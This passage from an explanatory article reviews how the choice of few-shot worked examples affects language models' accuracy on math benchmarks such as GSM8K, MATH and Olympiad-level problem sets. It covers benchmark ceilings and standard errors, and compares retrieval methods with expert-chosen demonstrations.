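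*RASPRef* (2026), which presents a method for refining prompts, reports 85.6% accuracy on 500 GSM8K problems with one fixed chain-of-thought prompt and 95.0% with solutions retrieved by embedding similarity. The 9.4-point gap is about five standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. But the fixed prompt is the only baseline. Without comparisons to random demonstrations and a tuned zero-shot prompt, it is unclear whether the gain comes from similarity, from having more worked solutions, or from answers in a form that is easier to score.

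### What developers advise

Developers of reasoning models tend to start without worked examples. As *From Harm to Help* reports, DeepSeek's team warned that few-shot prompts might hurt its R1 models and tested them without demonstrations. As of August 2025, OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models advised against chain-of-thought prompts such as "think step by step" and recommended trying a prompt without worked examples first, adding some only if needed.

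The choice still matters for base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Developers test these models to see how pre-training is going. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026), a developers' report, describes their scores as particularly sensitive to the quality and length of the demonstrations. On a set of 500 MATH problems, longer worked solutions generally raised accuracy. The developers therefore picked demonstrations that worked well for several models, in effect searching for a good fixed prompt.

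On harder problems, they dropped the demonstrations, because a short worked solution can lead the model to reason too briefly. But without demonstrations, the base versions of GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse than other base models.

### How little room is left

Even small models are now close to the limit on both GSM8K and MATH. In August 2026 tests by Singh and colleagues, five reasoning models with at most 8 billion parameters, given no demonstrations, averaged 91.7% on GSM8K and 90.7% on 500 MATH problems. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger, so their scores are probably in the high nineties. MATH may leave a little more room for improvement in some areas, since GPT-5.2 scored only about 76% on MATH's geometry problems in many-shot tests by Chung and colleagues.

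Cobbe and colleagues estimated that up to 2% of GSM8K's problems contain an error that breaks them, so a perfect solver might match only about 98% of the stored answers. If a model already scores 97%, the best possible selection method could add about 1 point, or 13 of the 1,319 test questions. Each score would have a standard error of √(0.97 × 0.03 / 1319), or 0.47 points, so a 1-point gain would not be significant in an unpaired comparison, which would need a gap of 1.3 points. A paired comparison could detect the gain, but only if the new demonstrations turned very few correct answers into wrong ones.

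This ceiling explains why the same method can look useful in one paper and useless in another. On GSM8K, GraphIC beat random selection by 2.0 points with GPT-3.5-turbo, which scored 80.8% with random examples, and by 0.6 points with GPT-4o-mini, which scored 92.9%. Both gains are small, but GPT-4o-mini had less than half as many errors left to correct.

### Where the choice still changes the result

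Some large models did gain a lot from well-chosen demonstrations. The gains had little to do with reasoning ability, since a model of any size can use a formula given in the prompt. On MathQA, where the pool contains near-duplicates, Llama 3 70B's accuracy rose from 60.6% with random demonstrations to 68.5% with the most similar ones.

The same model rose from 39.3% to 53.5% on Calc-Ape210k with the graph retriever. A 70B model should solve far more than 39% of these elementary problems, but the collection's bare equations lead it to answer without working through the steps. A demonstration with the right equation partly makes up for this. The gain might disappear if the model could reason first, which would be easy to test.

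Model size also matters, though less consistently. The graph retriever's lead over text similarity shrank as the models got larger, but in the AdaptMI tests, skill-matched demonstrations hurt the smallest Llama model. A good demonstration does not help a model that is too weak to follow it or strong enough not to need it.

Harder problems remove the ceiling. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, used 200 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad and a pool of more than 500,000 solved problems. They removed test problems from the pool and inspected the closest matches by hand. These are the average scores over three attempts for four of their five models:

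| Model | No demonstrations | Random | BM25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.0 | 23.1 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 28.8 | 24.5 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.6 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.6 | 41.8 | 48.9 |

BM25 beat random selection with all four models, by 1.8 to 7.1 points, and two of the models did worse with random examples than with none. With 200 problems, a single score has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so no single model's result is conclusive. All four models also answered the same problems, so their results are not independent. Still, these results are the clearest sign that the choice of examples matters for 2026 models.

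Across all five models, choosing examples with BM25 raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 points over zero-shot. Using the five nearest problems by embedding raised it by 4.0 points, but using only the nearest one raised it by just 0.3. Lee and colleagues also had a coding agent write and test 109 retrieval programs on 250 other problems. The best program produced a gain of 4.7 points, so weeks of tuning by hand would probably not have improved accuracy much more.

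*MathNet* goes one step further and compares an embedding model's choice with an expert's. It has 35 Olympiad problems, each of which experts paired with a problem that shares an idea or a lemma. One asks for a proof that a product of 2,014 consecutive whole numbers never equals a product of 4,028 others, under certain conditions. Its partner is about a billion consecutive numbers and two million. The models answered with no demonstration, with the problem that Google's embedding model retrieved, or with the expert's choice. People graded the proofs:

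| Model | Zero-shot | Retrieved by embedding | Chosen by experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 84.8 | 89.5 | 97.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.1 | 92.9 | 87.5 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 75.2 | 86.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.4 | 83.8 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 55.5 | 52.4 |
| Olmo 3 Think | 45.2 | 54.6 | 47.6 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 15.1 | 14.3 | 16.7 |

GPT-5 gained about 10 points from the expert's choice and DeepSeek about 12. But averaged over the seven models, the gain was almost the same with the expert's problem (5.4 points) as with the retrieved one (4.7). When language models graded the proofs, the expert's problem raised scores by 3.2 points and the retrieved one lowered them by 1.7. With 35 problems, most scores have standard errors of 5 to 8 points, so these results are too imprecise to show whether experts choose better than an embedding model.

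A separate test in *MathNet* shows more clearly what embedding models miss. The pool holds about 117,000 problems, including mathematically equivalent rewrites of each query and similar-looking versions that are not equivalent. The best models ranked the equivalent problem first only about 5% of the time. Google's model ranked it in the top five for 91% of queries when the rewriting was light, but for only 9% when it was heavy. In one heavy rewrite, a question about the divisors of a number became a story about a theatre manager arranging seats in rows. A solved problem of that kind would be an ideal demonstration, but retrieval by wording would rarely find it.
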